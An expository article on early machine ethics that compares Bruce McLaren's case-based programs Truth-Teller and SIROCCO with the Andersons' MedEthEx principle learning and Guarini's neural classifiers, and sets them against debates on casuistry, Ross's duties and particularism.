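# Bruce McLaren's case-based approach to machine ethics compared with principle learning and neural classification

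## The 2005 symposium and the moral theories behind the programs

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research concerned with making machines behave acceptably toward people and other machines. The older field of computer ethics deals with what people do with computers, including topics such as hacking and privacy. Machine ethics researchers have to explain how a program could work out an answer to a moral problem, or at least help a person find one.

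Bruce McLaren, a computer scientist, thought a program should compare a moral problem with other cases. He built two programs that do this. Truth-Teller compares pairs of dilemmas about telling the truth, and SIROCCO retrieves past cases and principles that bear on a new dilemma in engineering ethics. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wrote programs that use experts' verdicts to learn a rule for choosing between conflicting duties. Marcello Guarini, a philosopher, trained a neural network to sort descriptions of killing and letting die into acceptable and unacceptable. All of them used cases, but they disagreed about what a machine should take from a case. Moral philosophers had disagreed about much the same thing for decades.

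### The symposium

McLaren, the Andersons and Guarini all presented work at a symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, on November 4–6, 2005. The Andersons chaired it with Chris Armen, and it was one of eight symposia that AAAI, the main American association for AI research, held at the same time. The biographical note to Anderson and Anderson's later magazine article *Robot Be Good* describes it as the first international symposium on the subject. A contributor to AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021) traced much of the work in machine ethics to the 2005 discussions.

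AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers, which covered a wide range of ethical theories. The Utilibot project proposed a household robot that would maximize human well-being, using probability models to estimate the effects of its actions. The Andersons and Armen implemented two theories, one utilitarian and one built on conflicting duties. Thomas Powers, in *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), drew on Kant to suggest that a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing the maxim behind each one for consistency. Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues wanted to use deontic logic, a formal logic of obligation and permission. A year later, in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) wrote that a robot should perform only actions that someone can prove permissible in a logic that humans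 have selected. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki distrusted rules from ethicists altogether and proposed searching the web for what most people think and do.

Bill Hibbard, whose paper the organizers had rejected, complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper on implementation except Guarini's relied on logic, and that nobody considered reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. The first complaint is overstated, since Utilibot uses probabilities, Rzepka and Araki use word counts, and McLaren's case comparisons aren't deductive. Judging by the titles, Hibbard seems to have been right about reinforcement learning.

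In 2007 the Andersons published a report on the symposium and an overview of the field. They wanted what the philosopher James Moor had called an explicit ethical agent, a machine that represents ethical principles and can cite them to justify what it does. (An implicit ethical agent behaves well only because its designer constrained it to.) They argued that such a machine doesn't need consciousness or free will, which matter for holding it responsible but not for whether it picks the right act and can give an acceptable reason for it. They also noted that the work on learning from examples was all casuistry to some degree, and that McLaren's was the purer form. They thought casuistry alone isn't enough and that a program should extract a principle from the cases. Because an implementation can't be more complete than the ethical theory people accept, they recommended starting with medicine,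 where ethicists agree more often than elsewhere.

Participants in the 2005 symposium hadn't settled whether rules should come first. By 2025, the survey *Computational Machine Ethics* defined the field as implementing moral behavior in machines "given some ethical theories and rules".

### Casuistry and case-based reasoning

Casuistry is moral reasoning that settles a problem by comparing it with clear or already decided cases. It had a bad reputation for centuries. Viscount Bolingbroke, the English politician, complained in 1738 that its distinctions and exceptions destroyed morality, and the word still suggests clever excuses. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), arguing that moral understanding lies first of all in recognizing typical examples of things such as cruelty or fairness, which even a small child "knows at a glance".

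Part of their evidence came from their work with the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, a US body that struggled with principles from 1974 on, as the bioethicist Tom Beauchamp notes. Its members could often agree on what to do in a particular case, but not on why. If that is how moral agreement usually works, judgments about cases are firmer than the theories people offer to explain them, and a reasoner would do well to start from the cases.

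A casuist begins with a paradigm case, one whose right answer people agree on. Jonsen's *Casuistry as methodology in clinical ethics* describes arranging similar cases in a series and judging the new case by how it resembles and differs from the paradigm. Casuists still use principles. *Ethical issues in epidemiologic research and public health practice* explains that the casuist looks for maxims, short rule-like sayings such as "tell the truth", and asks which of them should govern given the facts.

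The philosopher Carson Strong turned this into a procedure for medical ethics, which McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, set out in five steps:

1. Find the middle-level principles and the duties of particular roles that bear on the situation.
2. List the courses of action open.
3. Find the factors, that is, the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. (Looking at other cases of the type helps.)
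4. For each option, find a paradigm case, real or hypothetical, in which that option would be justifiable, and the principle that would justify it.
5. Compare the case at hand with the paradigms and judge which it is closest to, in terms of the morally relevant factors present.

Suppose a man has cancer and his daughter asks the doctor not to tell him. Respect for the patient's choices, the avoidance of harm and the doctor's duty to inform are all relevant (step 1). The doctor can tell him or keep quiet (step 2). Cases like this differ in whether the patient has asked to know and whether he still has a decision to make about treatment (step 3). A patient who has asked for the whole truth and must choose between surgery and drugs is a clear case for telling, while one who has said he doesn't want to hear and has no decisions left is a clear case for silence (step 4). The doctor then asks which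 of those two patients this man resembles more (step 5).

That is easy for some patients. But a patient who has said he doesn't want to hear, and who has to choose about surgery, shares one factor with each paradigm. The five steps don't include weights for these factors, so the doctor has to judge, and two careful doctors might judge differently.

Critics of casuistry have attacked this sort of weakness, arguing that a different choice of paradigms yields a different conclusion, that a casuist can't critically examine the intuitions about cases from which the method starts, and that a pluralistic society may not share those intuitions. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions* adds that values can shift between an old precedent and a current case. Strong's version offers some protection against the problem of choosing paradigms because it requires one for every option, so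 someone following it at least has to look for the best case on the other side. Jonsen's version compares the new case with a single paradigm and a series of cases around it.

Computer scientists had meanwhile developed a similar method for their own reasons. In case-based reasoning, a program stores cases, retrieves those most like a new problem, and uses the comparison to handle it. The method doesn't require a general theory of the subject, which makes it attractive for what McLaren and Ashley call "weak analytic domains", where people have to justify their decisions with arguments or explanations but can't derive the correct answer by deduction or formal proof. Law is the standard example, because lawyers argue partly by analogy to decided and hypothetical cases. McLaren and Ashley held that practical ethics is also a weak analytic domain.

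They were interested in Strong's procedure because it requires abilities they thought case-based programs didn't yet have. A program would have to compare a problem with a paradigm in terms of the underlying principles and reasons, and let the details of the situation affect which reason takes priority when reasons conflict. They observed that people find this hard too, since principles are very abstract, cases are very specific, and a good moral reasoner has to use both at once.

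### Ross's duties and the missing ranking

W. D. Ross (1877–1971), an Oxford philosopher, approached conflicts between reasons by starting from principles. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and then getting a chance to help accident victims. Breaking the promise is clearly right. A utilitarian would say this is because helping produces more good. Ross says two duties conflict, to keep promises and to relieve distress, and the second is in the circumstances "more of a duty".

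Ross called these prima facie duties. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger one overrides it, and it doesn't disappear when overridden: the person who stops to help still had a real reason to keep the appointment. Ross listed seven, without claiming that the list was complete:

- fidelity (keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to lie)
- reparation (making up for one's own wrongful acts)
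- gratitude (returning services)
- justice (seeing that happiness goes to people according to merit)
- beneficence (making others better off)
- self-improvement (in virtue or intelligence)
- non-maleficence (not injuring others)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) counts five basic duties, because Ross argued that justice and self-improvement fall under the duty to produce as much good as possible.

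Ross gives some rough guidance for when these duties conflict. Non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence, so one shouldn't in general kill one person to keep another alive. A promise outweighs a small gain in total good. If keeping my promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it would produce 1,001 for B, I should keep it. Only a "much greater disparity" would justify breaking it. Ross doesn't say how much greater, and thinks nobody can. He writes that "there is no principle by which we can draw the conclusion" that an act is right or wrong on the whole. One studies the situation and forms an opinion, as one does with a poem, where reasoning from the particular beauties and defects doesn't yield a verdict on the whole.

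The political philosopher John Rawls objected that without some reasonable way of weighing the principles, rational discussion comes to an end, and he called a theory of this kind "but half a conception". Ross's answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that loyalty to the facts matters more than a tidy system. That may satisfy a philosopher, but it's less help to a programmer, because a machine that has seven duties and no way to rank them has no answer when they conflict, which is when someone would want to consult it.

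The Andersons therefore set out to supply the ranking, inspired by another of Rawls's ideas, reflective equilibrium. In this method, one adjusts principles and judgments about cases until they fit each other. One starts with confident judgments about particular cases, frames a principle that would account for them, and tests it on further cases. When the principle conflicts with a judgment, either may need to be revised.

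Ross already allowed a step from cases to principles. On his account, people first see that a particular act of promise-keeping is prima facie right, and only later, by reflection, grasp the general duty. But this step produces only the list of duties, not a rule for ranking them. The Andersons hoped that, in a narrow enough area of medical ethics, it could produce both.

### Particularism

This approach assumes that what a duty contributes in one case is evidence of what it contributes in the next. Particularists doubt this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes generalists as those who think morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists as those who deny this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines particularism as the view that the moral status of an act depends on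 how its relevant features combine in a particular context.

Ross is a modest generalist. He holds that one duty can outweigh another, but that each duty always counts in the same direction. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, rejects even that, and claims that a feature that counts against one act can count in favor of another. In ordinary conversation, for example, the fact that a statement is a lie counts against making it. In a bluffing game whose rules permit lying, it doesn't, and arguably it counts in favor, since bluffing is part of playing the game properly.

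A follower of Ross has a decent reply to this example. Ross derived the wrongness of lying partly from an implicit promise to speak truthfully, and people who sit down to a bluffing game have made no such promise. On this view, lies are objectionable because they break faith, and breaking faith always counts against an act. The particularist will then look for a context in which it doesn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same dispute about killing, where the principle against it needs an exception for self-defense, that exception needs another for self-defense that goes too far, and there may be no end to the exceptions. The real disagreement is over whether the list of exceptions ever ends, and a few examples won't settle it.

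Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued that there must be moral principles. Two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some natural, non-moral way, so there is some (possibly enormous) collection of natural descriptions such that any act fitting one of them is right. People learn to use the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new acts. According to the argument, they could do this only if the acts in the collection had something in common that a learner could recognize. A statement of what the acts have in common would be a moral principle.

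Dancy replies that learners don't need a common element. Typical birds fly and have feathers, but penguins don't fly and some chicks have no feathers. People still learn the word "bird" because they pick up the properties of a typical bird and ask whether a new creature has enough of them. Perhaps they learn "right" in the same way. This looks like a good reply to the claim about learning, though it leaves open what "enough" means.

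The dispute is also partly about what a learning system can do. Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how someone could classify situations without relying on principles. Guarini used neural networks to examine that suggestion and came to doubt it. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini's later paper, treats an analogy between two cases as a judgment of similarity along several dimensions at once, and treats short general standards about what counts for or against an act as attempts to name those dimensions. If that's right, a casuist who calls one paradigm "closer" than another is already using something like Ross's duties, whether or not anyone has written them down.

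## How McLaren's programs compare and retrieve cases

In Strong's five-step method, a casuist finds paradigm cases and then judges which is closest to the new case. McLaren and Kevin Ashley, a University of Pittsburgh researcher who had already modeled legal argument on a computer, started with the second task. Their program Truth-Teller compares two cases that a person has chosen, so it provides only the comparison used in Strong's last step. They built SIROCCO a few years later to find the cases.

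### What Truth-Teller starts from

A person encodes each dilemma for Truth-Teller, because the program doesn't read stories. The encoding is a semantic network, a structure of labeled links between people, actions and reasons. The people are the one who might tell the truth, the one who would hear it, and anyone else the decision affects. The actions always include telling the truth and some way of not telling it, such as lying or keeping quiet. A few cases offer a third action. For instance, Rick knows his father is having an affair and wonders whether to tell his mother, but he could talk to his father first.

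McLaren and Ashley illustrate the program with two dilemmas. Victor is a young lawyer running his own business. A client needs a complex transaction of a kind Victor has never done before, and he wonders whether to admit this. Terry coaches a Little League team and discovers halfway through the season that Sammie, the star player, is three months over age. Should he ignore it? Both men have to choose between speaking up and staying silent, and the encoder gives them these reasons:

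| | For telling the truth | For staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | The client's right to information as a consumer; the client's right to know about a professional's inexperience; avoiding some unknown future harm to the client; goodwill that may benefit Victor later | Money; professional status and opportunities |
| Terry | Setting an example of honesty for the children; upholding the rules of the game, for the sake of the other teams | A competitive advantage for Terry, Sammie and the team; sparing Sammie distress |

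The program also has general knowledge, including a hierarchy that groups about 80 relationships between people, such as family and commercial ones, under broader types such as high-trust and authority relationships. Another hierarchy groups reasons under fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm, four headings that McLaren and Ashley took from the philosopher Sissela Bok's work on lying. Each reason also has three attributes: how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic, and whether an ethical principle supports it. McLaren and Ashley included selfish and unprincipled reasons because they wanted the program to distinguish them from better ones.

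### From two cases to a comparison

Truth-Teller works in four phases. In the alignment phase, it matches what the two cases share. Victor and Terry can both tell the truth, so the program matches those actions. Victor's two reasons for disclosure have no exact counterpart in Terry's case, but they and Terry's reason to uphold the rules all fall under fairness in the hierarchy, so the program records an abstract match. It marks Terry's reason to set an example for children as a distinction because Victor has no similar reason.

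In qualification, the program estimates how much each reason matters, starting with each case on its own. The client's right to know about Victor's inexperience is rated high for trust and duty, because lawyers advise clients who depend on them. The reason is also tagged as principled, because the program contains a principle that professionals in this position should disclose their inexperience, and as altruistic, because it benefits the client. Its criticality is average, since the story mentions no grave consequences. Terry's reason to uphold the rules gets the same tags, except that trust and duty are only average, because a coach doesn't normally owe much to the players on other teams.

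Then the program compares strengths across the cases. Reason X is stronger than reason Y if either of these holds:

- X has higher criticality than Y.
- X is stronger than Y on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle, and weaker than Y on none of them.

Victor's fairness reasons are therefore stronger than Terry's, since they rank higher on trust and duty and are equal on the rest. If Terry's reason had been altruistic and Victor's selfish, neither would have been stronger, however large the gap in trust. The rule has no weights, so it can't balance one quality against another. Criticality is the exception, because a more critical reason is stronger whatever its other qualities.

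Taken literally, the rule can produce a contradiction. If reason X is more critical than reason Y, but Y has more trust behind it and the two are otherwise equal, then each is stronger than the other. McLaren and Ashley presumably meant the second condition to apply only when the reasons are equally critical.

The third phase, marshaling, selects what to put in the argument. The program first assigns the pair to one of five types:

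1. The cases have similar reasons both for telling the truth and for not telling it.
2. The possible consequences are critical in both.
3. The cases share reasons for one of the actions but not for the other.
4. They share no similar reasons for the same action.
5. They differ in how critical the consequences are.

Victor's and Terry's cases belong to the first type, since both people have fairness-based reasons to speak and benefit-based reasons to keep quiet. For this type, the program describes the similarities first, then lists whatever makes the argument for honesty stronger in one case than in the other. The fairness reasons appear in both parts of the text because they are similar in general but differ in their details.

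The last phase, interpretation, turns this material into English using a network of sentence patterns for that type of comparison. The resulting text gives one argument that honesty has better support in Victor's case, which is the greater trust and duty between a lawyer and a client. It gives four arguments that honesty has better support in Terry's case: he would be setting an example for children, his reason for silence is weaker because the competitive advantage is probably small, his reasons for honesty are all principled, and those reasons are all altruistic.

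Truth-Teller has no procedure for totaling the points, four for Terry and one for Victor, and no basis for counting them equally. A total wouldn't settle what either of them should do, because the program compares the reasons for honesty in one case with the reasons for honesty in the other. To give Victor a verdict, it would have to weigh the client's right to know against the money, and its rule for stronger reasons isn't used for that. A casuist could get a verdict from the comparison if one of the cases were a paradigm. If everyone agreed that Terry must report Sammie's age, and the reasons for honesty were stronger for Victor on every point, then Victor should tell the client. Here the points go both ways, so the inference fails.

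Two of Terry's four points look doubtful. Victor's reasons aren't all principled or all altruistic because he also hopes to earn some goodwill. If he didn't, he would have one less reason to be honest, yet his case would compare better with Terry's on principle. An extra, selfish reason to be honest doesn't weaken the case for honesty, so the qualification rules seem to mix up how pure a person's motives are with how good the grounds for the act are.

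### When a life is at stake

McLaren and Ashley also compared Victor with Josh, who meets a man he recognizes from the newspaper as a murderer at large. The man has killed two of his three ex-wives, and the third, Judy, is Josh's neighbor. The man asks Josh where she lives.

The program puts this pair in the fifth type. Its text first describes the consequences as different, with those for Josh being "life critical", and the dilemmas as difficult to compare. It then lists Josh's reasons not to tell, which are the danger to Judy and her family's distress, followed by Victor's reasons for and against telling, which it describes as far less critical. It doesn't compare the strength of the two men's cases for honesty.

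This is the sensitivity to context that McLaren and Ashley wanted. The Victor case is the same in both runs, but the program arranges the material differently and leaves out silly arguments, such as that Victor's duty to a client is a stronger reason for honesty than Josh's duty to a murderer.

This sensitivity is also limited. Josh's case is about as clear as one could find, and a casuist would want to use it as a fixed point for judging harder ones, but the program only reports that the stakes differ.

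### What the ethicists thought

Five ethicists graded Truth-Teller's comparisons, including Carson Strong, whose procedure had helped to motivate the work. In the first experiment, they read 20 texts that the program had produced for randomly chosen pairs of cases, along with one written by a graduate student in medical ethics and one by a law professor. The ethicists knew that the set was mixed but not which texts, or how many, came from the program. McLaren and Ashley asked them to grade the texts like short answers from undergraduates and to ignore clumsy wording unless it spoiled the substance.

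The scale ran from 1 to 10. For reasonableness, a 10 meant very reasonable and sophisticated, and a 1 meant totally unreasonable and wrong-headed. In a second experiment, the ethicists graded five comparisons between Victor and five other people, giving one set of marks for all five together. The mean scores were:

| | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 program texts | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
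| 2 human texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Victor compared with five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

One human text got the best marks, with 9 for reasonableness and 8.8 for each of the other two qualities. The other human text's marks work out to about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8, and two of the program's texts scored higher on all three. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging and described the program as "somewhat successful".

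McLaren and Ashley were cautious in their conclusions, since two human texts are too few to show how well people compare cases, and nobody had written a comparison of the same pair of cases that the program compared. They thought a stricter design would be premature because the test was mainly meant to find out what needed improving. They suggested that scores were higher in the second experiment because it was easier to see the program adapting when one case stayed fixed. That may be right, but the ethicists were also grading a whole set at once, and the five comparisons included the two that McLaren and Ashley chose to present as examples.

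Another reason not to read the scores as a contest between program and people is that the experiments tested what the program does once a person has supplied the reasons. Someone had already worked out that Victor's client has a right to know about inexperience and had entered it in the network, and noticing such reasons is a large part of moral reasoning.

In their comments, several of the ethicists complained that the program never considers what would follow if the facts were different. It takes Victor's transaction as given, whereas an ethicist would want to know whether an experienced colleague could supervise, or how much the client stands to lose. Casuists use hypothetical questions like these to discover which facts matter. McLaren and Ashley agreed that adding them would need a richer representation, and considered borrowing a technique from Ashley's legal work, in which a program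 modifies cases by changing their factors.

The ethicists also tended to question the abstract matches. One objected that the program connected enhancing one's professional status with making money just because both produce a benefit. McLaren and Ashley wondered whether the hierarchy needed a narrower heading, such as selfish benefits from a job, or whether people don't think about dilemmas that abstractly. The second possibility is more serious for the program, because its comparison of Victor and Terry depends on the abstract match on fairness.

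### An engineering code and its cases

Truth-Teller does not specify where its comparison cases come from. It also makes little use of principles, checking only whether a reason has one. For the next program, McLaren and Ashley chose a field with a written code, many decided cases, and experts who explain in writing how the code applies to each case.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American association, set up its Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to give expert opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. According to NSPE, the society's president appoints the board's seven licensed members, and the board has issued more than 650 opinions. The subjects include conflicts of interest, confidential information, credit for engineering work and unfair competition.

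Engineers need such opinions because the code is open-textured, meaning that its wording doesn't settle how it applies to new facts. It tells engineers to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public paramount, and to be faithful agents of their employers and clients. But is wasting public money a matter of public welfare? Does a faithful agent stop complaining once the employer has heard the complaint and rejected it? One could write a longer code, but the new wording would raise similar questions. (The passage that NSPE quotes in the code's foreword is more general still, and founds ethics on honesty, justice, courtesy and mutual interest.)

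The board had to answer both questions in its Case 82-5, which a later opinion, reprinted in EZ-PDH's *Ethics for Professional Engineers*, discusses as a precedent. An engineer at a large defense company documented excessive costs and delays by subcontractors, reported them to the employer, and kept pressing the matter after the employer rejected the reports. The board ruled that the engineer had no ethical obligation to keep pressing for a change or to report the matter to the authorities, but had an ethical right to do so as a matter of personal conscience. It noted that the case involved unsatisfactory plans and unjustified public spending but no danger to public health or safety. It added that it could have dismissed the matter on the narrow ground that the code didn't apply.

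Nobody could have deduced this ruling from the words "public welfare". Once the board has made it, engineers know that the code does not require them to go further when their employer has rejected reports of waste and nobody is in danger. A case involving danger to the public would show where such a duty begins.

McLaren and Ashley (2000), in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, argued that principles in such fields get their meaning from the cases to which experts have applied them. After studying hundreds of the board's opinions, they concluded that it's nearly impossible to define the principles intensionally, that is, by stating conditions from which one could deduce whether a principle applies. The experts instead define them extensionally, through cases, so a principle's definition grows with each new opinion.

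To use a past case as a precedent, one has to know which facts the board relied on. Case 82-5, for example, might apply to all disputes about money, or only to those in which the engineer has already complained to the employer. McLaren uses the term "operationalization" for the ways experts tie an abstract principle to the facts of a case. In the simplest technique, the board cites a provision and points to the particular events that satisfy or violate it. The board also cites earlier cases as similar or different, decides which of two conflicting provisions should prevail, and considers how its answer would change if the facts were different. The ethicists had found this last technique, "what if" reasoning, lacking in Truth-Teller.

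### How SIROCCO finds relevant cases

McLaren and Ashley's *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO* (1999) describes SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and Codes) as a program meant to help engineers and students analyze a new case by retrieving decided cases and the code provisions that the board has applied.

As with Truth-Teller, a person has to encode the case first. The encoder writes a chronology, a list of events in order, using a limited language with a fixed stock of expressions for what people did. Case 82-5 might come out roughly like this:

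1. A defense company employs Engineer A.
2. Subcontractors cause excessive costs and delays.
3. Engineer A documents the problems and reports them to the company.
4. The company rejects the reports.
5. Engineer A continues to press the matter with the company.

The order of events matters because engineers' duties often depend on what they knew and had already tried. An engineer who goes to the authorities before telling the employer is in a different position from one who does so only after the employer has refused to act. The encoding of each stored case also records how the board reasoned, including which provisions and earlier cases it cited and which events it connected them to.

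Retrieval has two stages. The first is a quick, rough pass that scores the stored cases by how many kinds of events they share with the new one and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The second tries to map the events in those cases onto the new case, so that each person plays the same part throughout and the events occur in a compatible order. It concentrates on the events that the board tied to a provision or a precedent.

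Suppose a new engineer reports that a subcontractor's supports for a public walkway are too weak, and the employer rejects the report. The first stage would probably retrieve Case 82-5, since most of the events match. But it would also be useful to retrieve a case about an unsafe building, in which the engineer's job, client and project are different but the board relied on a danger to the public. To justify giving that single similarity extra importance, a program needs a record of which facts the board connected to the provision on public safety, in addition to the facts themselves.

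SIROCCO outputs a list of provisions and past cases that may be relevant, with suggestions about how they bear on the problem, for example that one provision may override another. It doesn't decide whether the engineer acted ethically. For the walkway, a good answer would include the provisions on public safety and on being a faithful agent, along with cases in which the board dealt with a conflict between them. The engineer would still have to read the cases and decide what to do.

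Comparison and retrieval both depend on people encoding the facts consistently. If one encoder writes that the employer "rejects" a report and another writes that the employer "ignores" it, the program may treat two similar cases as different. McLaren and Ashley built a web tool to make encoders more consistent, and in their 1999 experiment they tested how much small variations in a case's description affected the first stage of retrieval.

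### Does operationalization help?

The main experiments tested whether SIROCCO could predict which provisions and past cases are relevant to a new problem, and whether its accuracy depended on the record of the board's reasoning. In 2000, McLaren and Ashley reported that SIROCCO made these predictions more accurately than competing approaches that lacked the operationalization information. In McLaren's 2003 experiments, SIROCCO did better than both a version of itself without that information and a program that searched the full text of the opinions.

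The comparison with the stripped-down version is more informative than the one with the full-text program. Both versions of SIROCCO work from the same encoded facts, so the careful encoding can't explain the difference between them. The remaining explanation is the record of how the board linked provisions to facts, which the theory of extensional definition predicts should matter. The full-text program used only the words of the opinions, while SIROCCO also relied on a person's reading of each case. SIROCCO's better results show that the whole method, including the human labor, retrieves better than a word search, but they don't show how much of the improvement is due to the program.

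Both results concern relevance. SIROCCO succeeds when it points to the material an expert would consult. This is a more modest achievement than getting the answer right, but it is still useful, because a person who consults the provision on confidentiality and overlooks the one on public safety is likely to go wrong before weighing anything.

A case-based program also inherits the limits of the board's authority. Each opinion shows how seven engineers read the code at the time. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* warns that opinions from before 1980 are provided for historical purposes and may no longer be valid, because the code and legal and regulatory requirements have changed. The volumes that McLaren and Ashley studied go back to 1958. Unless someone has recorded which opinions still stand, a program that retrieves an old opinion because its facts fit perfectly may give the engineer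 an answer that the board has since abandoned.

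## How the Andersons and Guarini learned verdicts from cases

SIROCCO gives engineers material to think about and leaves the decision to them, whereas the Andersons and Guarini wanted programs that would reach a verdict. In both projects, people supplied verdicts on a few cases, and the program learned from them how to classify other cases.

### From one duty to three

The Andersons' first program, JEREMY, written with Chris Armen and named after the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, calculates which action would produce the most net pleasure. It doesn't learn anything. For each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be (from 2 to −2) and how likely it is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers and adds up the products, so a "somewhat likely" chance of great pleasure for one person counts as 2 × 0.5 = 1. In *An Approach to Computing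 Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) replaced utilitarianism with a theory that has several duties, like Ross's, because utilitarianism could justify killing one person to save five.

MedEthEx, the program intended to supply the missing ranking of duties, handles one type of dilemma in medical ethics. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a healthcare worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy.

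Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. On non-maleficence, an action scores −2 if it will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 if it will probably prevent such harm. Beneficence works the same way for improvements in the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, because the worker is questioning the patient's decision but not forcing treatment. Accepting the decision scores +2 if the worker believes it is fully autonomous and +1 if not. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as pain or irrational fear.

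The program learned from four cases. The scores below are for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| Patient | Try again | Accept | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. Refuses medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumors about its safety | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
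| 3. Refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again |
| 4. Refuses simple surgery for a disfiguring growth on his face, because of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again |

The verdicts came from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus.

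### Four clauses and 18 cases

MedEthEx learns a relation called "supersedes", which holds when one action is ethically preferable to another. The team used inductive logic programming, which produces logical rules that cover the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Each training case provides one positive example and, with the two actions swapped, one negative example.

The program subtracts the second action's scores from the first's. For the first patient, accepting minus trying again gives −4, −4, 3. From the eight examples it learned four clauses, each of which sets a minimum for all three differences:

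| Clause | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 |
| 2 | ≥ −1 | ≥ −3 | ≥ −1 |
| 3 | ≥ 1 | ≥ −4 | ≥ −2 |
| 4 | ≥ −4 | ≥ 3 | ≥ −2 |

An action supersedes another if the differences meet all three minimums of at least one clause. No difference can be lower than −4, so a minimum of −4 has no effect and the first clause depends only on autonomy. Under this rule, the worker should try again if the decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some preventable harm or deprive the patient of a large improvement in quality of life. Otherwise the worker should accept it.

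This type of dilemma has only 18 possible cases: three levels of preventable harm, times three levels of benefit, times two levels of autonomy. In nine of them the refusal is fully autonomous. Accepting then leads by 3 on autonomy, so the first clause holds and the answer is to accept, whatever the harm. The other nine come out as follows:

| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
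|---|---|---|---|
| **No harm at stake** | Accept (clause 2) | Accept (clause 2) | Try again (clause 4) |
| **Some harm** | Try again (clause 3) | Try again (clause 3) | Try again (clause 3) |
| **Severe harm** | Try again (clause 3) | Try again (clause 3) | Try again (clause 3) |

The fourth clause also holds in the two lower cells of the last column, where the third clause already gives the same answer. If we count each case once, the four clauses account for 9, 2, 6 and 1 cases, the same counts that Anderson and colleagues give.

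Suppose a patient with a deep, dirty wound refuses a tetanus injection because of a false rumor. The injection could prevent severe harm but wouldn't otherwise improve his life. On preventing harm, beneficence and autonomy, trying again scores 2, 0, −1 and accepting scores −2, 0, 1, so the differences are 4, 0, −2. The first and second clauses fail because they require at least 3 and −1 on autonomy, and the fourth fails because it requires at least 3 on beneficence. The third clause holds because it requires at least 1, −4 and −2. With the actions swapped, the differences are −4, 0, 2 and no clause holds, so the worker should try again.

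According to the Andersons, the principle gave the right answer in all 14 cases that the program hadn't trained on. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 12 of the 14 answers follow from the training cases without any discovery about how duties trade off. If a worker should accept an autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, the worker should also accept one when less is at stake, and this inference covers eight cases. The program had to go further only in the other two, which include the tetanus case. In both, there was harm but no benefit at stake and the refusal wasn't fully autonomous.

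The team also thought the principle supported Ross's view that non-maleficence is the stronger duty, but this support is thin. One could instead treat harm and benefit alike, and try again whenever the refusal isn't fully autonomous and the differences on those two duties add up to at least 4. This rule fits all four training cases and disagrees with the learned principle about only one of the 18, in which some harm but no benefit is at stake. The only evidence for Ross's view is therefore the ethicists' verdict on that case.

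Anderson and colleagues used logical clauses instead of simpler fixed weights because they thought fixed weights couldn't express the relationships between duties. Their training cases support this. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be positive weights for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The first patient's case requires 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*), so *a* must be larger than *n* + *b*. The third requires 2(*n* + *b*) > 2*a*, so *a* must be smaller, and no fixed weights can satisfy both. But this result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal had a lead of 10 on autonomy instead of 3, the weights 1.5, 0.75 and 1 would reproduce all 18 verdicts. The important rule in the clauses is that a fully autonomous refusal should always be accepted.

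Outside the 18 cases, the clauses can contradict each other. For example, an action might be better than the alternative by 1 on non-maleficence, but worse by 4 on beneficence and by 2 on autonomy. It supersedes the alternative under the third clause, but the alternative supersedes it under the fourth. This doesn't defeat the approach, because the team expected to refine the clauses when new cases required it, in the spirit of reflective equilibrium. But someone should check the principle before using it for a different kind of dilemma.

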